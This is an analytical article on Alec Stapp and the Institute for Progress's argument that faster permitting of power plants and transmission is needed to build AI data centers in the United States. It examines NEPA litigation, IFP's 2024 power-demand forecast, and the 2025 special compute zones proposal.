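# Alec Stapp on energy, permitting reform and data centers for American AI

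## Alec Stapp's argument and the permitting problem it starts from, 2022 to mid-2024

Alec Stapp is co-founder and co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. IFP argues that the United States will keep its lead in AI only if it can quickly build data centers and the power plants and transmission lines that feed them, and that slow permitting (government approval to build) stands in the way. Stapp has written about permitting since 2022, at first for the sake of clean energy. His colleagues Tim Fist, Arnab Datta and Brian Potter did most of the later detailed work on AI.

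Stapp has a master's degree in economics and worked at other Washington policy organizations before the Institute for Progress (IFP), most recently as director of technology policy at the Progressive Policy Institute. He and Caleb Watney launched IFP on January 20, 2022. In *Progress is a policy choice*, Stapp and Watney (2022) wrote that its mission was to speed up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". An undated IFP page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation among its funders, and says that IFP takes no money from corporations or foreign governments. That rule would exclude AI companies and utilities, but not wealthy individuals. According to EA Forum's *Institute for Progress*, early funding included a $1.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy and donations from Sam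 Bankman-Fried and the brothers Patrick and John Collison.

### Four premises

The argument is easiest to judge when it is broken into steps, because different people have argued for different steps.

1. Leadership in AI depends on computing power. Fist and Datta make this case. They wrote a three-part series on the policies needed to keep advanced AI development in the United States, and in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview that followed the January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, they discussed the "ballooning demand for compute".
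2. Computing power depends on electricity. ChinaTalk introduced the same interview by calling new power capacity the key technological barrier to building data centers over the next five years. How much power AI needs is a matter of forecasting, and IFP published its forecast in 2024.
3. American rules make electricity slow to build. Here Stapp speaks for himself. In *Climate Relief Can't Wait for Utopia* (2022), an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that federal environmental reviews give "enormous power to anyone who wants to block or delay" an energy project.
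4. Rivals build faster. IFP's early permitting work has little on this. A September 2022 report quotes a mining executive who could predict the time and cost of a permit in most countries but not in the United States. The remark concerns predictability more than speed, and it names no rival.

IFP's list of Stapp's articles runs from January 2022 to November 2024. The titles cover permitting, pandemics, immigration and SpaceX, but none mentions AI's demand for power. The third premise is therefore the one that can be credited to him, and he first argued for it in relation to the climate.

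### Clean energy came first

Stapp's Atlantic essay appeared in October 2022, two months after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act with its large subsidies for clean energy. He argued that the money would produce little physical infrastructure unless permits came faster. The country would have to at least double its transmission capacity and cover hundreds of thousands of square miles with wind and solar farms, but local opponents were fighting such projects with laws that environmentalists had once used against oil and coal. He wanted the government to back many technologies as a venture capitalist does, expecting some to fail. His list included small modular reactors, "even at long odds", and geothermal power.

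Geothermal is the clearest case of unequal treatment. In *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment* (September 2022), which appears on Stapp's list of publications, the Institute for Progress reported that a geothermal project could trigger up to six federal environmental reviews and wait ten years to start. Oil and gas companies drill similar wells but have exemptions for some of that work, and the institute proposed giving geothermal exploration the same exemptions. It also noted that a federal regulator can approve the route of an interstate gas pipeline, while a power line needs local, state and federal approval.

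Some of the numbers from this period are weaker evidence than IFP suggested. The report counted 18,581 megawatts of offshore wind stuck in permitting, against 974 megawatts operating or under construction, and Stapp used the ratio of nearly twenty to one in The Atlantic. Slow reviews would produce such a ratio, but so would a young industry with many proposals and few finished projects, even if agencies worked quickly. Stapp also cited an R Street Institute analysis in which renewables made up 65 percent of the energy projects in progress or planned. That figure supports his narrower point, that clean energy has more to gain from faster permits because so much of it is still unbuilt, but it does not show that reviews treat clean energy worse.

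In Asterisk's *Moving Past Environmental Proceduralism*, Stapp and Potter distinguished substantive environmental laws, which limit pollution, from procedural ones, which set steps an agency must follow before it acts. They credited substantive laws with the great successes: the end of leaded gasoline, the recovery of the ozone layer, and the control of acid rain through a cap on sulfur dioxide with tradable permits. They proposed putting a price on greenhouse gases and tightening the standard for fine particles in the air in exchange for lighter procedure. Their best example of the procedural burden is a clean paper-recycling mill that the Natural Resources Defense Council, a group that sues to enforce environmental law, tried to build in New York City in the 1990s. The head of the project spent nearly all his time seeking permits, neighbors objected, and the mill was never built.

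### How NEPA works

Stapp and IFP focus most on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a procedural law in force since January 1, 1970. It applies when a federal agency takes a "major" action, which includes issuing a permit or license. A private power line can therefore need a NEPA review because it crosses a navigable river or federal land. Federal funding can also trigger a review. IFP cites a government study in which 33 state transport departments had avoided federal highway funds, partly so that NEPA would not apply.

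The agency then chooses among three levels of review.

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that the agency has already found to have no significant effects, such as buying snow-blowing equipment for an airport. IFP's 2022 report estimated 35,000 to 45,000 of these a year.
- An environmental assessment is for cases where the agency does not know whether the effects will be significant. If it finds that they will not be, it says so formally and the project goes ahead. IFP estimated 5,000 to 10,000 a year.
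- An environmental impact statement is the full study, with alternatives and public comment, for actions likely to have significant effects. Agencies finish only about 100 a year, but those include most big pipelines, power plants and transmission lines.

NEPA only requires the agency to study a project's effects and publish them. One official told researchers that "you can pave paradise with a NEPA document". The agency does not have to pick the greenest option or refuse a harmful project.

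The act contains no right to sue, so opponents rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which opens the federal courts to anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) describes how courts handle these suits. The judge asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, a test that favors the agency. If the agency fails the test, the judge can send the review back for correction and leave the permit in force. More often the judge also cancels the permit, which lawyers call vacatur. The judge can also issue an injunction, an order to stop building. The judge can issue a preliminary injunction before ruling on the merits if the challengers show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm otherwise, and that fairness and the public interest favor a halt.

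Which of these the judge picks matters a great deal. In February 2019 the utility Dominion Energy switched on a power line across the James River in Virginia, after more than seven years of permitting. Three days later an appeals court ruled that the Army Corps of Engineers should have studied the effects more fully, and canceled the permit for 17 towers already standing in the water. A lower court later restored the permit while the Corps did the extra study, so the line kept running. That study was still unfinished seven years on, according to IFP.

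IFP's 2026 article cites government data showing that the median impact statement took more than four years from the formal notice that the review had begun to the final document. IFP used an older average of 4.5 years in 2022, and the House Committee on Natural Resources (2025) repeated it in a hearing memo. Both figures leave out preparation before the notice and lawsuits after the decision. They also mostly describe reviews that began before 2023, when Congress passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which gave agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment.

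### The litigation doom loop

IFP considers such deadlines inadequate because it thinks the fear of lawsuits is what makes reviews long. An agency that expects to be sued writes its review to hold up in court, adding studies that nobody needs for the decision. The guideline for most impact statements was 150 pages, but the average in 2018 was 661. If Congress shortens the review without addressing the lawsuits, the agency may produce a thinner document that is easier to challenge in court. IFP's 2022 report cites Bureau of Land Management land plans that took longer overall when their drafts were written quickly, because public comments forced heavy revision. *Whither Permitting Reform for NEPA* (2026), a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, also judged the 2023 page limits and deadlines inadequate.

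Datta, then IFP's director of infrastructure policy, and James Coleman, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, gave the problem its name in *We must end the litigation doom loop* (April 2024). In this loop, an agency reviews and approves a project, opponents sue, and a court blocks the approval and orders more review. The new approval then brings a new lawsuit. Since nobody can say how many times this will repeat, investors either demand a higher return or stay away.

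Their example was Cardinal-Hickory Creek, a power line meant to connect 161 renewable energy projects to the grid and serve customers in Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin. Federal agencies studied it from 2016 to 2020 and prepared a full impact statement, and four of them jointly approved it. Conservation groups sued, and in early 2022 a federal court struck down the plan to run the line through the Upper Mississippi River National Wildlife and Fish Refuge (Public News Service, 2022). The companies challenged the ruling and proposed a land swap with the Fish and Wildlife Service, which Defenders of Wildlife opposed as a bad precedent. In spring 2024 a judge blocked the line again. Datta and Coleman wrote that it had "essentially no end in sight" and estimated that each year of delay could add 150,000 to 2 million tons of carbon.

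The owners put the line into service in September 2024, about eight years after the review began, and IFP acknowledges in its 2026 article that the project has "so far escaped 'doom'". The case shows that a finished impact statement gave the developers very little certainty, since they spent roughly as long getting from approval to operation as they had spent on the review. It shows NEPA's own effect less clearly, because other laws also protect refuge land, and a limit on NEPA lawsuits would not have prevented claims under those laws.

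IFP proposes a time limit on injunctions, an idea its 2022 report took from a 2019 law review article by Coleman. After a fixed period, a court could still order more study but could no longer stop construction on NEPA grounds. The 2022 report suggested two years from the start of the review. The Institute for Progress' *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform* (2023), also on Stapp's list, proposed three years, or four years with a 60-day window for seeking a preliminary injunction. Datta and Coleman settled on four years. The 2023 paper also proposed a political trade in which Republicans would get limits on lawsuits and Democrats a federal requirement that neighboring regions be able to exchange a minimum amount of power.

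### How much delay does NEPA cause?

Several legal scholars think IFP misidentifies the cause of permitting delays. Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, list as myths the beliefs that NEPA is the center of the permitting problem, that federal reviews cause most delays and failures, and that opponents routinely use environmental law to fight new infrastructure. Hudson (2023), in *The National Environmental Policy Act*, opposes both repeal and reform for similar reasons, arguing that impact statements and lawsuits are uncommon and that delays have other causes. In *An "Abundance" of Questions*, the Environmental Law Institute makes the same criticism of the more recent bills in Congress.

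The raw counts support these critics. Federal courts have historically heard 100 to 150 NEPA cases a year, or about one for every 270 to 550 reviews, based on IFP's own estimate of 40,000 to 55,000 reviews. Disagreement among appeals courts also created a rough natural experiment, because some federal rules designating habitat for endangered species went through NEPA review and others did not. The University of Utah's *Do we have to choose between speedy development and the environment?* (2022) reports on a study of more than 600 of these rules, in which those with a NEPA review were finished over three months sooner on average. This is evidence against the view that NEPA always adds time. But habitat rules are very different from transmission lines, partly because they have no construction loans that accrue interest during a lawsuit.

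The figures are different for large projects. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, a 2024 Breakthrough Institute study that IFP relies on, covered 387 cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of them. Even when they won, the median time from the agency's approval to the final ruling was nearly two years, and 7 percent of projects stayed in court for more than six years. Ten organizations brought 48 percent of the challenges to energy projects. Breakthrough interprets these results to mean that the main effect of litigation is delay. But the sample excludes cases that ended in a lower court, which were probably shorter, so two years is likely too high for NEPA lawsuits in general.

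IFP's best answer to the low number of lawsuits is its 2023 argument that lawsuits "cast a shadow" over reviews that never reach a court. If agencies pad thousands of documents to guard against a hundred lawsuits, counting the lawsuits will miss most of the burden. This is plausible and has some direct support. In a 2014 study, for example, Forest Service staff reported pressure to include material they thought unnecessary. Nobody has measured how many months the padding adds. Among academics, Liscow takes a position close to IFP's in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (2025). He calls NEPA a significant contributor to slow and expensive building, and would cut back litigation at the end of the process while strengthening public participation at the start.

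IFP now concedes much of the point about staffing and other laws. Its 2026 article describes repairs to a small bridge over a coastal stream, which could need two separate Army permits, a state approval, a Coast Guard permit and consultations with two agencies over two kinds of fish, all apart from NEPA. IFP also writes that limiting what courts can order "will not hire more staff". Some delays have nothing to do with permits. Datta told Lawfare, a site on law and national security, that building up the nuclear supply chain alone, including its workforce, could take a decade.

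Both sides also have trouble separating NEPA's effects from those of other laws, because agencies often carry out their duties under other statutes as part of NEPA review. IFP's 2022 report questioned NEPA's benefits on this ground, since the good results might come from the Clean Air Act or another law. The same doubt applies to delays, since four years spent on an impact statement may include time that another statute would have required anyway. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found a "considerable gap" in research on the act's effects after five decades. In 2025, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* still described the effects of litigation as poorly documented. In 2022, IFP had asked Congress to make every agency post its pending reviews on a central public dashboard, partly so that NEPA's effects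 could be studied.

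## The 2024 forecast of AI's power needs and how it has held up

In June 2024, the Institute for Progress (IFP) began applying its permitting argument to AI in a three-part series, *Compute in America*. Potter wrote the first part, and Fist and Datta wrote the second (October 2024) and third (early 2025). Stapp is not an author of any of them.

Potter's part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (Institute for Progress, 2024), mostly explains how data centers work. A large one draws 100 MW or more, about as much as 75,000 homes, and turns all of it into heat that the cooling system has to remove. Potter thought available power was "fast becoming the binding constraint" on building more of them.

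American data centers used about the same amount of electricity for ten years after 2007, while internet traffic worldwide grew more than 20-fold. Potter still expected their power use to rise substantially, though by less than a simple extrapolation would suggest, because there was little left to save on cooling and other overheads and demand was growing much faster. In 2007 a typical large data center used 1.5 watts on these overheads for every watt that reached the computers, but by 2024 the best ones used about 0.1 watts. The computing needed for the leading AI models was growing four- to sevenfold each year.

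### From computing to gigawatts

Fist and Datta forecast AI's power needs in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, which the Institute for Progress published in October 2024. They started from the computing used to train the largest models, which had grown about fivefold a year for 15 years. They considered whether developers would run out of text to train on, but expected images, video and machine-written text to fill the gap.

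A developer can meet some of this growth without a faster cluster by training for longer or using more of the chips' capacity. OpenAI did both with GPT-4, which took about 70 times as much computing as GPT-3 on a cluster only six times as fast. The training run lasted 95 days instead of 15, and the chips ran at 33 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 20 percent.

Both methods have limits. Perfect use of the chips would save a factor of 2.5 compared with the best practice of 2024. A training run can usefully last about 14 months, 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's. Beyond that, the developer would do better to start later with newer chips and software. Multiplied together, the two limits allow at most an 11-fold saving. At fivefold growth a year, that lasts log 11 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.5 years, after which the cluster itself has to grow.

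Fist and Datta concluded that by 2030 the largest clusters would need about a million chips and 5 GW of power. The power figure depends heavily on company plans, above all a leaked Microsoft and OpenAI plan for a supercomputer of up to 5 GW as early as 2028. For Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, they assumed about 1 kilowatt per chip, including its share of the server, plus 30 percent for cooling and other overheads. At that rate a million H100s would draw about 1.3 GW, so a 5 GW cluster would need either chips that use much more power or several million H100s.

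### 130 gigawatts against 30

Fist and Datta estimated that AI data centers across the industry could need 130 GW more in 2030 than in 2024, while American power generation would grow by only 30 GW. They inferred that, if this happened, most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the first number is for the whole world and the second is for one country. The two numbers also do not fit the range that Fist and Datta give in the same report. 130 is 433 percent of 30, but their range for AI's growth is 60 to 330 percent of American growth. They do not explain the difference, but their five estimates suggest a reason.

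| Estimate of added AI demand worldwide | GW | Share of 30 GW | Share of 32 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips produced | 130 | 433% | 406% |
| The same, with more efficient data centers | 105 | 350% | 328% |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm (to 2028) | 90 | 300% | 281% |
| The same, with more efficient data centers | 78 | 260% | 244% |
| Goldman Sachs | 20 | 67% | 63% |

The published range fits the second and last rows if American growth was about 32 GW before rounding. It apparently leaves out the highest estimate, the one in the headline. For that estimate, Fist and Datta start from 4.8 million chips in 2023 and assume 50 percent growth a year, which they say gives about 40 million chips a year by 2030. That growth rate actually gives 82 million, and production would pass 40 million in about 2028.

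The American figure comes from a 2021 government outlook and seems to measure average output rather than capacity. In an op-ed, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar cites data showing that the United States added 29 GW of new capacity in 2023 alone, and China 355 GW. The outlook's date matters more than its unit, because a 2021 forecast shows how much generation utilities would need to meet the demand they expected before the AI boom, not the most they could build.

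A forecast for the United States alone makes a fairer comparison. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic estimated that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. That is still more than the 30 GW, though Anthropic buys a great deal of computing and would benefit from more supply.

The forecast of 130 GW of world demand has held up well. Fist and Datta put AI's power use at around 10 GW in 2024, and their path implied 15 to 20 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that running all the AI chips sold by then would take about 30 GW. Some of the gap arises because Epoch assumes that every chip runs at its full rated power. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that chips become roughly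 40 percent more efficient each year. Together, these rates imply that the power needed for each year's new chips is growing by nearly 80 percent a year.

### The largest sites in 2026

The biggest AI data center in November 2026 is run by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing equipment at 1,037 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling. The largest site under construction is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 MW in spring 2028, or about 2.7 GW with cooling. These are estimates from satellite images and permits, and about one in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4.

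Therefore, no single site will match the leaked 5 GW plan in 2028, but IFP's own date of 2030 is still within reach. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace it would pass 5 GW in autumn 2028. The sites now under construction imply a doubling about every 17 months, which would reach 5 GW around the end of 2029. This slower pace may be too pessimistic, because Epoch leaves out projects that have not broken ground.

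Fist and Datta also expected clusters to span several sites, which makes the target easier to reach. Epoch projects that OpenAI's Stargate program alone will exceed 9 GW across seven American sites by 2029. OpenAI may not train one model across several of them, though, because chips that are far apart take longer to exchange data and a delay in one place holds up the rest.

The forecast of a million chips has come true early, at least when measured by computing power instead of physical chips. Epoch AI rates Colossus 2, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's company xAI, as equal to 1.4 million H100s in 2026, running on less than 1 GW. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than the fivefold growth in the forecast. If training keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will have to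 make up the difference with longer runs, better use of chips or linked sites.

The least accurate prediction so far is that most new capacity would go abroad. Most of the sites on Epoch's list are in the United States, even though the list includes smaller sites when they are in other countries. The five largest planned sites are all in the United States.

### Why speed matters more than price

AI companies have been willing to pay a lot to get power quickly, and an example in the third part of the series shows why. The Institute for Progress report puts the capital cost of an AI data center at about $45,000 per H100. Over a working life of four years, that is $11,250 a year. The chip uses up to 700 watts. Fist and Datta assume that it runs at 80 percent of that on average, that cooling and other overheads add 25 percent, and that power costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

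700 W × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 per kWh ≈ $552 a year

Electricity costs about 5 percent as much as the hardware. If the price of power doubled, the chip's total yearly cost would rise by less than 5 percent. If the chip sat idle for one month, the owner would lose about $940 of its value, enough to pay for 20 months of electricity.

The idle chip is an extreme case, since a company that sees a delay coming can use its chips elsewhere or buy them later. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (June 2026) more carefully estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. That is a little over 5 percent of the data center's total value, which is still a strong reason to hurry.

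IFP wants firm power for the same reason, since a chip that sits idle after sunset costs just as much to own as one that keeps running. In October 2024 Fist and Datta called solar and wind mostly unsuitable for AI. A few months later they accepted that enough batteries would solve the problem, and Fist told ChinaTalk that large-scale storage was already better than gas in many areas.

### Gas

Fist and Datta recommended behind-the-meter generation as the fastest way to power a large cluster, because new transmission lines and grid connections could take ten years. For the first few years, that power would come mostly from gas, since the technology is mature, permits are comparatively easy to get, and a developer can build an efficient plant in as little as three years.

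By early 2025, Datta and Fist had become more cautious about gas. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A gas plant can take up to 20 years to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last about four years. Each time the chips are replaced, their owner can move to a site with cheaper power, leaving the plant without a customer. Datta told ChinaTalk that relying on gas "oversimplifies the issue", and Fist expected gas to be obsolete within about ten years.

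Developers have chosen behind-the-meter generation anyway. Michael Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports figures from Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. Developers had announced about 90 GW of this generation by June 2026 and more than 100 GW by October. Between those months, operating capacity nearly doubled and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. Cleanview's tracker covers piston engines and fuel cells as well as turbines, so developers have some ways around the turbine shortage.

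BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has a higher count. According to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*, developers have proposed 181 GW worldwide, 165 GW of it in the United States. BloombergNEF does not treat these announcements as a forecast of what companies will build.

Utilities and other power companies are planning more gas too. In *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, a 2026 analysis for the research group Global Energy Monitor, Jenny Martos counts 378 GW of American gas capacity in development, up 50 percent in six months. Heatmap used the same group's data for *The U.S. Is Building Natural Gas Power Twice as Fast as China* (2026). That comparison is an exception to the fourth premise of IFP's argument, that rivals build faster, but it covers only gas, and China gets most of its electricity from coal.

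### Nuclear

IFP saw three prospects in nuclear power. Existing plants could help soon, but few have power to spare. Microsoft agreed to buy all the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, at an above-market price so that its owner could afford to restart it. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from another Pennsylvania plant, but utilities brought legal challenges, arguing that the deal would raise other customers' costs.

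New large reactors would come too late. The most recent American project, Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took more than 14 years and went $17 billion over budget. Even a reactor begun in 2024 and built at the pace of the best Chinese projects would not have been finished until around 2030. Ben Della Rocca, who helped write the Biden administration's order on AI infrastructure, told ChinaTalk that he could not see nuclear power solving the problems of the late 2020s.

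In 2022 Stapp favored backing small modular reactors, which should in principle be quicker to build. As of 2024 only Russia and China had any running, and their first projects took 11 and 9 years to build. Suppliers were also waiting for orders before expanding, and customers were waiting for suppliers.

The failure of NuScale's first project shows how this goes wrong. NuScale had the only small reactor design licensed in the United States, and planned to build six units for a group of utilities in Utah. The utilities agreed to buy 26 percent of the output at $59 per megawatt-hour. Materials and interest rates then became more expensive, and NuScale asked them to take 80 percent at $89. They refused, and the project ended despite $1.4 billion in government funding. (The Institute for Progress report prints both prices per kilowatt-hour, which would make the power several hundred times as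 expensive as ordinary industrial electricity.)

An increase of $30 per megawatt-hour was too much for the utilities, which have to justify their costs to regulators and customers. The same increase would add about $184 a year to the cost of running an H100, or 1.6 percent of the yearly capital cost, which an AI company could easily pay. But a power purchase agreement pays only after the plant starts running, so it does little for investors who fear the plant will never be finished. Fist and Datta therefore preferred deals like Amazon's $500 million investment in X-energy, another small-reactor company, and wanted federal financing to cover more of the risk.

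### Geothermal

IFP is most enthusiastic about geothermal, which is also the option closest to Stapp's own work, since he co-wrote the 2022 report that proposed lighter reviews for it. Fist and Datta base their case on the number of wells needed. An enhanced geothermal unit has one well that sends cold water down into fractured rock and two that bring hot water up. Each unit can produce about 10 MW, so 5 GW would take 500 units, or 1,500 wells. American companies have drilled several times that many shale wells in a single year, and about 61 percent of oil and gas workers have skills that transfer directly to geothermal. If all the wells drilled in the five main shale regions over five years had been geothermal, they could have supplied more than 130 GW.

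The calculation shows that the country has enough rigs and crews, but Fist and Datta assume that every unit would yield 10 MW and that someone would pay for 500 of them. Their main working example was a Fervo project that supplied 3.5 MW to Google's data centers in Nevada, less than a thousandth of what a 5 GW cluster needs. Fervo was also building a 400 MW plant in Utah and planned to start the first 70 MW in 2026. A 5 GW cluster would need about a dozen 400 MW plants.

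### Transmission

New transmission lines face the longest delays. The United States added about 4,000 miles of line in 2013, but only about 500 a year a decade later. A new line took ten years on average, and permitting took up much of that time. Developers also need the right to build on all the private land along the route. One line from Kansas to Indiana needed the agreement of 1,700 landowners.

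In 2024, nearly 12,000 power projects were waiting in interconnection queues to connect to the grid. Their generating capacity totaled 1,570 GW, more than that of all existing American plants combined. That number overstates how much will be built, because developers usually withdraw more than 70 percent of such projects. One reason is that they have to pay for grid upgrades, which can cost half as much as the plant or even as much as the plant itself.

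Equipment has since become a bigger obstacle. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, a 2026 article from the New York University research institute DRI, reports waits of four to five years for transformers, up from two to two and a half years before the AI boom. The utility AEP Ohio has stopped connecting new data centers because its grid cannot carry the load.

### Is power really the bottleneck?

Some analysts think the worry about America's power supply is overdone. In December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues at Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. A Council on Foreign Relations article also questions the consensus that AI requires an expensive expansion of the power system.

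The costs support them. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts a 1 GW data center at about $30 billion, including chips, and a gas plant big enough to run it at about $3.5 billion. A company that can afford the data center can also afford the plant, even at a much higher price. Slow growth in the past is also poor evidence that the country cannot build, since demand was rising by less than 1 percent a year and the country needed few new plants. Supply sometimes grew quickly where there was a reason to build. Works in Progress notes that peak solar output on the main Texas grid rose from 4 GW to 29.8 GW in under five years.

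The reply is that spending more does not get data centers power sooner. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats electricity as the binding constraint and cites waits of up to seven years for a connection in Northern Virginia. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and blames power equipment. Local opposition has also stopped some projects, so power is probably not the only cause.

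Works in Progress takes a position between the two, arguing that the country has enough energy but has difficulty connecting data centers to it. This fits the evidence best. Developers are building their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid, and the largest sites have kept growing at close to the pace Fist and Datta expected. The shortage has made AI power dirtier and more expensive and has delayed many projects, but it has not so far driven the largest clusters out of the country.

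The evidence is mixed for Stapp's part of the argument, that American rules make electricity slow to build. Permits explain much of the delay to transmission lines, and federal reviews hold back geothermal drilling on public land. But they do not explain a five-year wait for a transformer or a sold-out turbine factory, and faster permits would increase the number of customers waiting for both kinds of equipment.

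## Special compute zones: the 2025 proposal and what the government adopted

In the third part of *Compute in America*, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) published in early 2025, Fist and Datta proposed special compute zones, regions where the federal government would speed up permits and help finance power plants so that companies could build AI clusters of at least 5 GW. Companies that accepted the help would have to protect their models against theft by foreign governments. Fist alone wrote a shorter version on rebuilding.tech, *Establishing Special Compute Zones*.

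### Trading power for security

Training a leading model takes a huge investment in chips and electricity, but anyone who steals the finished model can run it for much less. Fist and Datta think American companies still spend too little on security because they are racing each other. A company that puts money and engineers into stopping Chinese state hackers may fall behind a rival that does not. If the hackers succeed, much of the harm falls on the public rather than the company. Fist and Datta cite a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, which concluded that adequate protection would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Companies also lack the intelligence agencies' expertise, so money alone would not be enough.

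Fist and Datta preferred to offer companies something in exchange for more security work rather than have the government order every company to do it. They thought faster access to energy was the most valuable thing the government had to offer. The Carnegie Endowment's estimate of the cost of a one-year delay, scaled up to a 5 GW cluster, comes to more than $25 billion. A company would accept a lot of security work to save that year. But the trade only works if the government can deliver power sooner, and if companies that refuse the security terms do not get the same help.

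Companies can train a model wherever there is power, but they tend to serve it from data centers closer to their customers, which need their own copies of it. Fist and Datta would apply the security requirements to the builders, operators and users of AI data centers. That would protect the copies only if the rules also covered data centers outside the zones.

### Biden's order and its three gaps

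Fist and Datta presented their plan as a correction to an executive order President Biden signed on January 14, 2025, in his last week in office. The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease to AI developers. The target was to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Developers would pay all costs, including environmental reviews.

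IFP saw three gaps in it:

- The order opened federal land without a comprehensive plan for faster permits, even though building there triggers NEPA. It also did nothing about the shortage of gas turbines.
- It required clean power, while Fist and Datta thought gas would have to supply much of the power at first.
- Its security requirements were too weak to stop the most capable attackers.

IFP overstated the clean-power rule when it said the rule allowed only clean energy. Developers had to buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, but a gas plant counted as clean if it captured and stored at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide. IFP's complaint still holds in practice, because few developers in a hurry would have built such a plant.

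The order already included much of what IFP proposed on security. Leases had to require that the site and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, meet federal security standards. Operators of the leading data centers also had to sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to help it test models on the site for national security risks. The main difference was what companies got in return. Biden offered a site and a path through permitting at the developer's expense, and IFP wanted to add federal loans, priority for equipment and relief from NEPA.

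### The five actions

IFP first wanted the president to appoint an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies, someone who knew the federal bureaucracy, the energy business and the private sector. Fist and Datta compared the job in size to the Apollo program or the interstate highways.

The czar would then oversee a review of federal land and other assets. Fist and Datta wanted places that already had power lines and other infrastructure, such as retiring coal plants and old nuclear sites. Their example was Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons and now houses a commercial nuclear plant. Amazon and X-energy reportedly planned small reactors nearby.

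The third action was to use the Defense Production Act. Title I of the act lets the president make suppliers fill certain orders first, and IFP proposed using it for gas turbines, transformers and switchgear. This would speed up deliveries to the prioritized data centers but delay them for other buyers, including utilities that need the same transformers. Title III could increase the supply through loans and purchase commitments that expand production. IFP wanted to attach security terms to that money, as Congress had done with subsidies for chip factories.

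The last two actions were new categorical exclusions from NEPA and a set of security programs. IFP started from existing federal security standards, including the strictest level the Defense Department uses for contractors, but considered them incomplete. It also wanted government hackers to test AI data centers by attacking them, intelligence agencies to help screen staff and track chip shipments, and researchers to develop chips that resist physical tampering.

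### A loan for a reactor

Fist and Datta used a hypothetical small modular reactor to explain what a new exclusion could do. The developer applies for an Energy Department loan to cover some of the costs of design, site studies and licensing. But the department cannot pay until the NEPA review ends, which in practice means waiting for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve the reactor. The developer has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on this work before then, and loses all of it if the commission rejects the reactor.

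IFP proposed a categorical exclusion for early steps that do little or no physical harm, such as design work, test drilling and buying materials. The Energy Department could then pay out the loan in stages as the developer reached agreed milestones. The reactor would still need a full review and a license. IFP compared its proposal to an Agriculture Department exclusion for routine financing, and cited government figures showing that the Energy Department typically completes a categorical exclusion in one or two days.

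This is a modest change compared with most of IFP's ideas, and it addresses a real mismatch between when developers need money and when they get it. But if the project failed, taxpayers would bear part of the loss. The change could also weaken the later review, because a department that has already paid for reactor parts has a financial reason to want the project approved.

### Testing the legal claims

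IFP's legal case for using the Defense Production Act is much weaker. Fist and Datta argued that Title III lending can proceed "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and that this could let agencies shorten or waive NEPA reviews, or override state environmental rules and local zoning. They conceded that projects under the act have needed NEPA reviews so far and that federal regulations require them. Fist's shorter version recommended using the clause to waive NEPA but omitted this concession. A court could easily read the phrase more narrowly, as lifting the usual limits on how the government lends money. Developers who relied on IFP's reading would risk the kind of lawsuit that the zones are supposed to prevent.

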